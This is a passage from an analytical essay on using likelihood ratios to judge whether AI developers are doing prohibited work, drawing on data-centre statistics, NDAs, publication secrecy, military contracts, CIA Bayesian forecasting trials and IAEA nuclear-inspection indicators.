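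An analyst who counts real developers can't be sure that all of them are innocent. This hardly matters for common signs. In the earlier example of 2,000 data centres, 100 of which house prohibited work, guards stand outside 90.25% of all sites and 90% of the civilian ones, so either figure will do. It matters a lot for rare signs such as flight tests, which take place at 2.45% of all sites but only 1% of the civilian ones. An analyst who used the first figure would calculate a ratio of 12 instead of 30, because violators run 30 of the 49 sites with flight tests. A survey of the whole industry therefore understates the strength of strong signs, though it is a good guide to weak ones.

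### Very large clusters

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other public records. In late November 2026, its estimates covered 99 data centres with a combined IT power (the power available to the computing hardware) of 15.7 gigawatts. The table lists the five largest by power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

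| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all have large commercial AI or cloud businesses. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For companies like these, the probability of owning a very large cluster is close to 1, so the likelihood ratio for owning one can't be much above 1.

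Private companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines. The largest sites have grown even faster. In September 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's records, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months, and Colossus 2, now the largest, has nearly 15 times as many. An analyst who set 100,000 as the threshold for concern in 2024 and never revised it would now flag sites with 7% of the largest site's capacity.

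These figures show who owns the big sites, not how many civilian developers own one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes only sites that will have a capacity of roughly 100 megawatts or more when complete, so small developers hardly appear. Suppose that 1% of all firms that build AI own a very large cluster, compared with 95% of programmes trying to build a superintelligence that some future law bans. The ratio would be 95, but almost all of that would be evidence that the owner is a leading developer, not that it is breaking the law. Once the analyst knows the owner is a leading developer and compares it with others, the ratio falls to about 1.

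The data are also much thinner outside the United States. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of the same data, attributes to the limits of open sources. One Chinese site that Epoch has studied, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A cluster with a million H100-equivalents would be unremarkable for a large American company, but three sites are too few to judge how unusual it would be for a Chinese one.

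Even if an analyst establishes a cluster's size and owner, the owner may not be the party whose intent matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic uses it. A single site can also run jobs for many customers at once, so its size is only an upper limit on the computing power any one of them is using there. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that different workloads can draw identical power, so measuring a site's electricity use doesn't establish what it is running either.

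Computing time that the operator can't explain would be a better sign than size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets a verifier check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register covers 50 million, the other 22 million (31%) are unexplained.

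Whether a 31% gap is suspicious depends on how large the gap is at ordinary sites. Epoch AI estimates that these data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Power isn't a direct measure of chip-hours, but the estimate suggests that an innocent operator could easily have a gap of 31%. The same gap would be more suspicious if similar operators left only 5%. No figures for ordinary gaps in chip-hours exist yet, and outsiders don't have the access needed to collect them.

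### Secrecy about sites

Data-centre developers are often secretive before they have installed any chips. Most commonly, they ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they will discuss a project. The best count comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent freedom-of-information requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found at least one NDA with a data-centre company in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

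Bonds and Newby found NDAs in 25 of 31 localities. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), an NPR story, gives the figure as 25 of 31 projects. If that were the rate for projects, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1.24. But the rate for projects can be lower than the rate for localities, because a locality with several projects has several chances to sign an NDA. If a county has three projects, and each independently has a 42% chance of involving an NDA, the county has an 80% chance of at least one. The likelihood ratio could then be at most about 2.4.

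The true rate may be higher than that. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that Bonds considers the count low because some officials may define public records in a way that lets them withhold the agreements. The article also describes an NBC News review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies. "A majority" is vague, but it puts the ceiling below 2 for projects like these. The review may overstate how common NDAs are, because journalists are more likely to hear of a project when residents are already complaining about secrecy.

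To someone outside the deal, all this can look like a cover operation. Kainz describes three men who offered a Kentucky farmer $10 million for 250 acres. One said he represented a Fortune 100 company but would not name it, say what it wanted to build, or give his own name. Five months later, local officials said at a public meeting that a data-centre developer was scouting the county. In Louisiana, officials signed agreements for a $3.6 billion campus under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". In Arizona, the company behind "Project Blue" was Amazon Web Services, according to a county memo.

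The reasons given for these NDAs are ordinary. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reports that developers want to stop competing towns from learning which properties they are considering, and to protect their tenants' names, financing terms and engineering designs. Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, which is behind the Louisiana campus, told NPR that the company's main reason was securities law. News of a planned campus could move the share price, and an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Officials also sign NDAs for projects other than data centres. Reporters who requested public records found at least 54 that elected officials in Louisiana had signed since early 2024, for many kinds of project.

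Some companies have begun to pledge not to use NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November, though Saxena notes that the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. If companies keep these pledges and more companies make them, an NDA will become better evidence of a prohibited project. For example, if the share of civilian projects that insist on an NDA fell from 80% to 30%, while 90% of prohibited projects still insisted on one, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.1 to 3.

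Because NDAs are so common, their absence could be more informative than their presence. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana is getting a $10 billion data centre, and the parish president chose not to sign any NDAs for it. Local officials posted the land deals, the water and power agreements and the full contract on the parish website. If 5% of prohibited projects and 20% of civilian ones did without NDAs, this openness would cut the odds of a violation to a quarter of their previous value. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the documents cover land, water, power and tax breaks, and a violator could publish all of those without revealing anything about what the chips will compute.

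### Secrecy about models and findings

Developers have also become less open about how they train their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the mixture of sources. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, the hardware, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Other leading commercial labs also guard their methods, though some developers that let anyone download their models still publish detailed reports. A figure of 90% for commercial labs is a reasonable assumption, but a proper count would require listing the labs, deciding which details matter and checking each lab's reports year by year.

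There is also no count of unreleased models. This gap matters less, because any developer that tests a model before release has an unreleased model during testing. The probability that a leading developer has one at any given time must be close to 1.

A striking recent case of secrecy concerns weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement the companies published on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

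If a foreign analyst had learned in November that two American AI companies had found ways to attack widely used cryptography and were discussing them only with their government, that would have fit a secret programme to read other countries' messages. It would have fit responsible disclosure equally well, since security researchers commonly tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. If 95% of the people in either position would withhold their methods, the withholding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the analyst tell the two apart.

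The announcement is better evidence than the secrecy. In it, Anthropic urges people who rely on the cryptography to move to newer standards quickly, and anyone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have a strong reason not to warn them. If 10% of would-be exploiters and 70% of responsible finders would issue such a warning, it divides the odds of exploitation by seven. The analyst could also consider that Anthropic had recently released papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject, so it was not silent about cryptography in general. It presumably withheld the other findings because they were more dangerous to reveal, which would be a reason for silence whether the work was civilian or prohibited.

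### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Silence was good evidence in one famous case. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942 Flyorov searched foreign physics journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Western specialists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret because somebody was trying to build a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The British and the Americans were in fact both working on a bomb.

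The inference worked because nuclear physicists normally published so much. They produced about a hundred papers on fission within a year of the news breaking in early 1939, and important results would ordinarily have led to more papers. If the silence had a probability of 0.9 with a bomb project and 0.05 without one, the likelihood ratio would be 18, which would raise a prior of 20% to 82%.

The estimate of 0.05 for the probability of silence without a bomb project may be too low, because the war gave physicists other reasons to stop publishing. Many had left their usual research to work on radar. If the probability was 0.3, the ratio falls to 3 and the same prior rises only to 43%. Checking whether the same institutes were still publishing on other kinds of physics would help separate the explanations. If they were, a general move to war work would be a poor explanation for the silence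 on fission.

Flyorov's reasoning from the missing fission papers would reveal little about a commercial AI lab today. Perhaps 90% of ordinary labs are silent too, so the likelihood ratio for silence could not exceed 1.11. The closest modern equivalent to the missing papers would be a research group that abruptly stops publishing about one subject but continues to publish about most others. Several rival groups stopping at the same time would be stronger evidence, although they might all have noticed that the subject had become profitable.

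### Military contracts

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). These four companies were among the leading American developers of general-purpose models, so a military contract hardly distinguishes one such developer from another. Four companies are too small a sample to establish a rate of 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives five out of six, or 83%, so the likelihood ratio can be at most 1.2.

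A contract award also becomes outdated as evidence of intent. In early 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was better evidence of the company's intent than the original award. If a treaty banned fully autonomous weapons, a company that had risked its military business rather than permit that use would be less likely than its competitors to be building them. Most companies with military contracts never dispute the terms publicly, so outsiders seldom see such evidence.

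*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the best data for China. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, for work ranging from language models to autonomous vehicles and logistics systems. The notices listed 3,789 organisations as bidders, and 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

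McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts. Close to three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers. Eleven of the 15 largest suppliers, however, were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Some universities without well-documented links to the defence sector also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

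Military work is clearly not confined to a few arms makers, but the study doesn't show what share of ordinary Chinese AI firms have a military contract. It shows that three-quarters of repeat winners report no state ownership, whereas calculating the share an analyst needs would require counting the firms without a contract. If China had 5,000 firms and institutions capable of supplying AI, the 1,560 winners would be 31% of them, and the ceiling on the ratio would be 3.2. If it had 20,000, the winners would be 8%, and the ceiling would be nearly 13.

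The true share is higher than these sums suggest, because the notices leave out classified contracts and a batch from early 2023 is missing. McFaul and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents all the PLA's AI purchases, and they expect that many of the nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the data are not under US sanctions, so an analyst who used sanctions to identify military ties would underestimate the share even more and overestimate how much a tie reveals.

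The size of a contract might be more informative than its existence. The average value in the 2,090 notices that gave one was about $256,000, which could be a sideline for a company that sells mostly to civilians. By contrast, 25 organisations won 23% of all the contracts. But heavy dependence on the army mainly shows that a firm is a defence contractor, and most defence contractors do lawful work. An analyst would need to know what a particular contractor is delivering to tell whether it is breaking a rule, so notices that describe the product are more useful than any count of contracts.

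### Choosing the comparison group

All of these rates depend on whom the analyst counts as an ordinary developer, and that choice can matter more than any counting error. Suppose that a programme doing prohibited work keeps its methods secret with probability 0.95, commercial labs doing civilian work with probability 0.9, and universities with probability 0.1. The table shows how much secrecy raises the probability of a violation from a starting value of 5%, for different mixes of commercial labs and universities.

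| Civilian comparison group | Probability of secrecy | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 0.10 | 9.5 | 33% |
| 20% commercial labs | 0.26 | 3.7 | 16% |
| 50% commercial labs | 0.50 | 1.9 | 9.1% |
| 80% commercial labs | 0.74 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Commercial labs only | 0.90 | 1.06 | 5.3% |

The right row depends on what the analyst already knows about the owner. An accuser could pick the first row and the accused company the last without either making an arithmetic error. If a shell company hides the owner's identity and 80% of comparable civilian sites belong to commercial labs, the ratio is 1.3. If the owner is known to be a commercial lab, the ratio is 1.06.

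Suppose that 100 of 2,000 sites house prohibited work, and that commercial labs run 80% of both the prohibited and the civilian sites, while universities run the rest.

| | Secret prohibited sites | Secret civilian sites | Share of secret sites that are prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial labs | 76 | 1,368 | 5.3% |
| Universities | 19 | 38 | 33% |
| All | 95 | 1,406 | 6.3% |

An analyst who compares a secretive commercial lab with universities will put the chance of a violation at 33%, when the real figure for such labs is 5.3%. People probably make this mistake without noticing, because academic science is the usual model of how research should be done, and a company that doesn't publish looks abnormal by comparison.

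The prior odds and the rate of secrecy among violators have to refer to the same group as the denominator. The table assumes that one site in 20 is prohibited among both universities and commercial labs. If only one university in 200 did prohibited work, the prior odds would be 1 to 199, and a ratio of 9.5 would still leave the probability below 5%. The rate of secrecy among violators may also differ between the two groups. A university that published normally while hiding its prohibited work would look as open as other universities. If only half of the violators at universities were visibly secretive, the ratio there would fall from 9.5 to 5.

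A narrow comparison group is more relevant but has few members. An analyst judging an American company with a giant cluster, unpublished methods and a military contract might find only three or four similar companies, and one unusual member would change the estimated rate by 25 percentage points or more. A broader group gives a steadier estimate, but of a less relevant rate. For common signs the choice is fairly easy, because even a rough count of close competitors shows that most share them. For a rare sign, its absence in three or four competitors can't establish whether its true rate is 1% or 10%, a difference that would change the ratio tenfold.

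The analyst should also choose a comparison group that matches the case in location and date. That means comparing an NDA in Virginia in 2025 with other agreements there at the time, and a Microsoft project in 2027 with other projects under the company's new policy. Labels such as "university" can mislead. A Chinese university that wins PLA contracts may have more in common with a defence contractor than with an American university that publishes everything, so the analyst would do better to group it by its customers than by its name.

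### Rough ratios and better signs

The ratios in this table are judgements for someone who already knows roughly what kind of developer is involved. They are based on the assumption that nearly all violators show the sign, so they are about as high as the evidence allows.

| Sign | How common it is among ordinary developers | Rough ratio | Narrower sign that would tell more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large cluster | Close to universal among the largest US technology companies; poorly known in China | 1.0–1.2 | Much more unexplained computing time than at similar sites |
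| NDA with local officials | At least one in 25 of 31 Virginia localities; used in most of the 30-odd proposals in the NBC review | 1.1–2, and probably rising | The operator still hides who uses the site after it has opened and competitors know where it is |
| Unpublished training methods | Perhaps 90% of leading commercial labs; no proper count | About 1.1 | A group that still publishes on most subjects abruptly stops on one |
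| Unreleased model | Close to universal among developers that test before release; no count | About 1 | The developer finishes testing, gives no reason for holding the model back, and adapts it to a task the rule forbids |
| Withheld security findings | Common practice; no count | About 1 | The finder warns nobody who could fix the flaw |
| Military contract, leading US developer | All four of the companies in the July 2025 awards | At most 1.2 | The contract pays for something the rule forbids |
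| Military contract, Chinese firm or university | At least 1,560 winners in two years; total number of suppliers unknown | Unknown; at most 3 if there are 5,000 suppliers, 13 if there are 20,000 | The award notice describes a product the rule forbids |

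## The view that many weak signs can be added up

An analyst seldom has to rely on just one of these signs. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so many weak ones could make a strong case. Raising the probability of prohibited work from 5% to 50% takes a combined ratio of 19. Five independent signs with a ratio of 2 each are enough, since their combined ratio is 32. If each sign has a ratio of only 1.1, it takes 31 of them.

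The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), illustrates the effect with two boxes of poker chips. One box is 60% red and 40% blue, and the other has the opposite mix. Somebody draws chips from one box, putting each back, and has to guess which box it is. A single red chip favours the mostly red box by a ratio of only 1.5. But drawing 12 red and 8 blue chips gives odds of about 5 to 1, and drawing 56 red and 44 blue gives about 130 to 1.

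Weak signs have also settled real questions. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to work out whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of the *Federalist* papers. They compared how often words such as "upon" and "whilst" appeared, and the combined evidence pointed to Madison for all twelve, as Nicholas Schweitzer recounts in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976). Each word was weak evidence, but they could estimate how weak by counting how often each man used it in other essays. Similarly, CIA analysts who identified army units from photographs began with educated guesses, such as a 90% chance of seeing ten tanks in a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance in an infantry one, and later improved them by studying known units.

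Analysts can't study known AI violators in this way, so they have to guess the numerator of each likelihood ratio, and their errors multiply when the ratios are combined. If an analyst gives 31 signs a ratio of 1.1 each when the true ratio is 1.0, the combined ratio is about 19 instead of 1.

Even if the signs counted so far are independent, together they are only weak evidence of a leading American developer's intent. Multiplying the highest ratios in the last table for such a company yields about 3.2, which raises a prior probability of 5% to 14%. The lowest plausible ratios raise it only to 6%.

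An analyst who looks for more signs will also find some missing, and each missing sign counts against the prohibited hypothesis. If 55% of violators and 50% of civilian owners show a sign, finding it has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and finding it missing has a ratio of 0.9. A violator will lack nearly half of such signs, so the analyst gains only about 0.02 decibans per sign on average and would have to check nearly 600 to reach even odds. The figure of 31 applies only if every sign the analyst looks for is present.

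### The CIA's trials

Psychologists at the University of Michigan gave the CIA a reason to combine signs by formula. They asked subjects to judge how much more likely each event in a series would be if war were coming than if peace would hold. When these ratios together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the subjects' overall judgement was typically about 2 to 1, and when they implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, it was about 6 to 1. In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed a procedure that used Bayes' theorem to combine analysts' judgements of individual items.

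An early test replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. It began in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. By mid-September the evidence had brought the odds to 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. American aircraft photographed the missiles on 14 October. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the people who chose the likelihood ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome. It also depended on the opening odds. If these had been 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 10 to 1 against.

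The replay also showed how much the evidence shrinks when analysts avoid double counting. More than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles in Cuba before 1962, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Zlotnick treated several reports of one event as a single unit of evidence, and did the same with successive photographs of one anti-aircraft site. One unit combined reports of friction between Castro and Moscow, and had a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. Another combined hints that Cuba would be safer from September onwards, and had a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5. The model used the reliability as an exponent, which moved both ratios closer to 1, and together the two units multiplied the odds by only 1.06.

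American intelligence had collected a huge amount about Cuba, but on comparatively few subjects. With so few units of evidence, the starting odds strongly influenced the final odds. Zlotnick thought the best an analyst could do might be to report how far the evidence had moved the odds.

Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972) describes a later trial on a question that was still open, whether the Soviet Union would attack China. On 30 August 1969, six senior CIA analysts estimated the probability of an attack in September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Every week they gave a new estimate in the ordinary way. They also judged how likely each event on a shared list would be if an attack was coming and if it was not, and a formula turned those judgements into a second estimate. A typical event was that the Soviet army had called up no reservists.

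The Soviet Union did not attack, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. The calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%. A single outcome can't show whether the formula is more accurate or just lowers most estimates when most people start low.

Fisk valued the method as a record of how each analyst weighed the evidence, and didn't claim that it forecast better. The records showed, for example, that the analyst who started at 85% considered the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk also admitted that it was sometimes hard to make a complete list of events without overlaps.

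In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research used the procedure for regular reports on possible wars, including one in the Middle East. Analysts submitted items they thought relevant, a coordinator merged them into one list, and each analyst privately judged how likely each item would be under four hypotheses about the next 30 days. In a worked example, an Israeli minister says that the country's economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst gives this statement a probability of 0.99 if Israel is planning a major attack on Syria and 0.80 if it is not, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. Eleven independent items of that strength would raise it above 50%, but eleven similar speeches by the same minister would not be independent.

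The calculated probabilities moved away from 50–50 sooner and further than the analysts' intuitive ones, and they correctly pointed to no war. But Schweitzer acknowledged that the studies had successfully predicted only non-events, and that the method's predictive value would be hard to know until one of the wars happened. There were other problems:

- A few analysts adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted, which the office largely stopped by no longer printing names beside the calculated trends.
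- The four hypotheses overlapped and did not cover every possibility.
- News reports rarely mention that nothing has changed, so the coordinator sometimes added an item asking how likely it was that only the listed events would occur.

Zlotnick explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) that better tests are hard to arrange because surprises are rare and nobody can pick them in advance. In the earlier example of 2,000 data centres, an analyst who called them all civilian would be right 95% of the time and miss all 100 violators. A record of correctly predicted non-events is therefore weak evidence that adding up weak signs would catch a violation.

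Zlotnick also found that evidence goes out of date. A government's assurance about its plans is weaker evidence a month later, because the government may have changed its mind. Other evidence affects the event the analyst is trying to predict. President Kennedy was more likely to warn Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba if the missiles were coming, but he meant the warnings to make their arrival less likely.

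### When signs share a cause

The main objection to multiplying the ratios is that real signs are seldom independent enough. Good stated that the calculation requires the signs to be independent under each hypothesis, a condition called conditional independence.

A large power contract, like the substation next to a large cluster, adds almost nothing once the analyst knows about the cluster. Suppose again that 60% of prohibited programmes and 50% of comparable civilian ones have a very large cluster, a ratio of 1.2. In both groups, 95% of programmes with such a cluster also have a large power contract, compared with 5% of those without one. The contract on its own has a ratio of 1.18, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1.42. The correct figure is still 1.2, because the contract is equally likely in both groups once the cluster is known. If orders for cooling equipment, transformers and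 network cable follow the same pattern, multiplying the ratios for all five signs gives 2.3 instead of 1.2.

Signs can also depend on each other because a hypothesis covers several situations. Zlotnick considers a case like Heuer's, in which a country moves troops to a neighbour's border, but here the move follows a series of threats. The threats have already made it implausible that the country intends nothing, so the remaining alternative to invasion is extreme pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely if the country intends extreme pressure as if it intends to invade, so their likelihood ratio is about 1.

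"Civilian" is a similarly broad hypothesis. Suppose violators show each of four signs with probability 0.9. One in ten civilian owners is a leading developer and also shows each sign with probability 0.9, while the other civilian owners show each with probability 0.1. Within each of these three groups, the signs are independent.

| Signs seen | Ratio if the analyst assumes independence | Correct ratio | What the latest sign multiplies the odds by |
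|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 125 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 625 | 10 | 1.01 |

After two signs, the analyst knows that the owner is probably either a leading developer or a violator, and more signs of this kind won't help distinguish the two. The correct likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 however many signs the analyst collects, because a tenth of civilian owners look just like violators. Treating the signs as independent would raise a 5% probability that the owner is a violator to 97%, when the correct figure is 34%.

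Dependence between signs can also make them stronger evidence together than multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would suggest. Suppose that half of civilian sites and half of prohibited ones advertise computing for rent, and that 10% of civilian sites and 20% of prohibited ones have no outside network connection. The ratios are 1 and 2, so multiplying them gives 2. But it is hard to rent computing to outsiders without a connection, so perhaps only one in 1,000 civilian sites shows both signs, while one in 20 prohibited sites does because it uses the rental business as a cover. The correct ratio is then 50. An analyst may learn more by looking for signs that rarely occur together at civilian sites than by adding another sign to the list.

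### How far the total can move

People can agree on every piece of evidence and still get very different totals. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) shows this for process tracing, which political scientists use to test explanations of a single case. In the paper's invented example, a researcher has 12 observations about why a democracy collapsed. Nine support the explanation that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power, and three support the rival explanation that institutions failed. One of the nine is a secret memo that sets out the elites' plan.

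The researcher gives the memo a ratio of 50, the other supporting items 5 each and the opposing items 1/5 each. The product is 156,250. A colleague gives the memo only 2, the other supporting items 1.5 each and the opposing items 1/1.5 each, for a product of about 15. Both would favour the first explanation if they started from even odds. But if they started by giving it a probability of 5%, the researcher would raise that to 99.99% and the colleague to 44%.

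López and colleagues propose counting the observations instead of guessing how strong each one is. They assume a pool of everything the researcher could have observed. If the favoured explanation is right, more than half of the pool supports it, and if the rival is right, at most half does. For each explanation, they average the probability of getting nine supporting items out of 12 over every share it allows. The average is 0.147 for the favoured explanation and 0.0071 for the rival, a ratio of 20.67. If a critic chooses the share that helps the rival most, exactly half, the ratio falls to 2.73.

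The figure of 20.67 assumes that the observations are independent. The table shows how it changes if every pair of observations is correlated, and how each resulting figure affects a prior probability of 5%.

| Correlation between observations | Ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.67 | 52% |
| 0.02 | 13.78 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 8.93 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 5.51 | 22% |
| 0.20 | 3.10 | 14% |
| 0.30 | 2.21 | 10% |

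A correlation of 0.02 is too small to detect in 12 observations, but it reduces the combined likelihood ratio by a third. Correlation also makes lopsided evidence more common by chance. If the pool is evenly split, nine or more of 12 observations will support the favoured explanation 7.3% of the time when they are independent, and 29.3% of the time when their correlation is 0.30.

A biased search has a similar effect. López and colleagues treat a ratio of 20 as the threshold for strong evidence, and the ratio in the example falls below that if the researcher is just 1% more likely to find a supporting item than an opposing one. The bias is probably much larger for someone watching a data centre from outside, who can photograph the fence but can't see that the computers inside are running shopping assistants.

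These calculations are useful for testing how fragile a conclusion is, but counting signs would be a poor way to judge an AI programme. The model treats every item as equally strong unless the analyst adds weights, so a count of nine to three gives 20.67 even if all the signs are weak. Nine signs with a ratio of 1.1 and three with a ratio of 1/1.1 multiply to only 1.8. The model also assumes that if the work were civilian, at least half of the available evidence would point that way. For a leading developer, most of what outsiders can see may look mildly suspicious whatever the work is for.

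### Grading signs in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors also face large amounts of ambiguous evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside the sites the agency was inspecting. The IAEA then began looking harder for hidden activities, and in the late 1990s it drafted the Physical Model, a technical encyclopaedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, to help its staff recognise them.

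The IAEA's Physical Model lists the equipment, materials and techniques that indicate each step of the nuclear fuel cycle. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains that agency staff and consultants rate each indicator strong, medium or weak by how specific it is to one step. This is close to diagnosticity, since a specific indicator rarely appears when other steps are under way. But the ratings help inspectors judge whether a particular process is taking place, not whether somebody wants a bomb. If inspectors find enrichment at a site the state should have declared but did not, the state is in breach whatever its motive.

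Reed and Feldman propose two further ratings. One is intrinsic importance, which is how necessary an indicator is to the step. The rotors of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, can be made of maraging steel or carbon fibre, so neither material is essential. Importance corresponds to the numerator of the likelihood ratio, so the absence of a very important indicator can be useful evidence.

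The other proposed rating is relevance to nuclear applications. Finding uranium hexafluoride is strong evidence of some nuclear work, so an inspector would always want to know why it was there. It is only weak evidence of which step is taking place, because it is used in several enrichment processes and other steps.

The strength of an indicator can also depend on the stage of the work. A machine that winds carbon fibre belongs in a workshop that makes centrifuges, not in an enrichment plant. Reed and Feldman therefore propose reorganising the Physical Model to cover the periods before, during and after a plant's operation.

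A similar guide to AI would probably rate a very large cluster high for importance to a superintelligence project but low for specificity. Labelled training pictures of missile launchers would be much more specific to targeting software, but less important, because a developer might use simulated pictures instead. Words such as "weak" and "strong" can't be multiplied, which might be an advantage, because inspectors can use them to choose what to investigate next without turning thirty weak indicators into a number that looks like proof.

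### Environmental sampling and its missing AI equivalent

Inspectors can sometimes follow up a weak indicator with a very strong one. In environmental sampling, they wipe surfaces in and around a plant with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles that stick. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Enrichment plants release particles too small to see and very hard to clean up completely, and each keeps the composition the process gave it.

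Suppose inspectors find particles enriched to 90% at a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel. If the probability of finding them is 0.80 when the plant has made weapons-grade uranium and 0.01 when it has not, the likelihood ratio is 80, and the finding raises the probability that the plant has made it from 5% to 81%. The main innocent explanation is contamination from elsewhere. After inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, the government said they had come in on imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later concluded that the evidence tended to support this for most of the particles.

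Sampling depends on access to facilities. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times, rather than once, as it had declared. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) notes that the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit the facilities where the agency took samples.

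Measuring quantity reveals less than measuring composition. If a plant's records show more plutonium than inspectors can find, somebody may have removed the missing material, some may be stuck in the equipment, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the accounting methods of 1995 could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant reprocessing much more than 100 tons of spent fuel annually. Unexplained chip-hours at an AI data centre are ambiguous in the same way.

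AI has no known equivalent of the uranium particle. A chip that has trained targeting software looks the same as one that has trained a translation model, and its working memory empties when the power goes off. The trained model comes closer because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a product of the work. An inspector who had them could test whether the model can guide a drone to a target unaided. But the owner could delete or move the file before the inspector arrived. A general model might also pass without having been trained for that purpose. If 90% of banned targeting models and 45% of ordinary leading models passed, a banned model would be only twice as likely to pass as an ordinary one.

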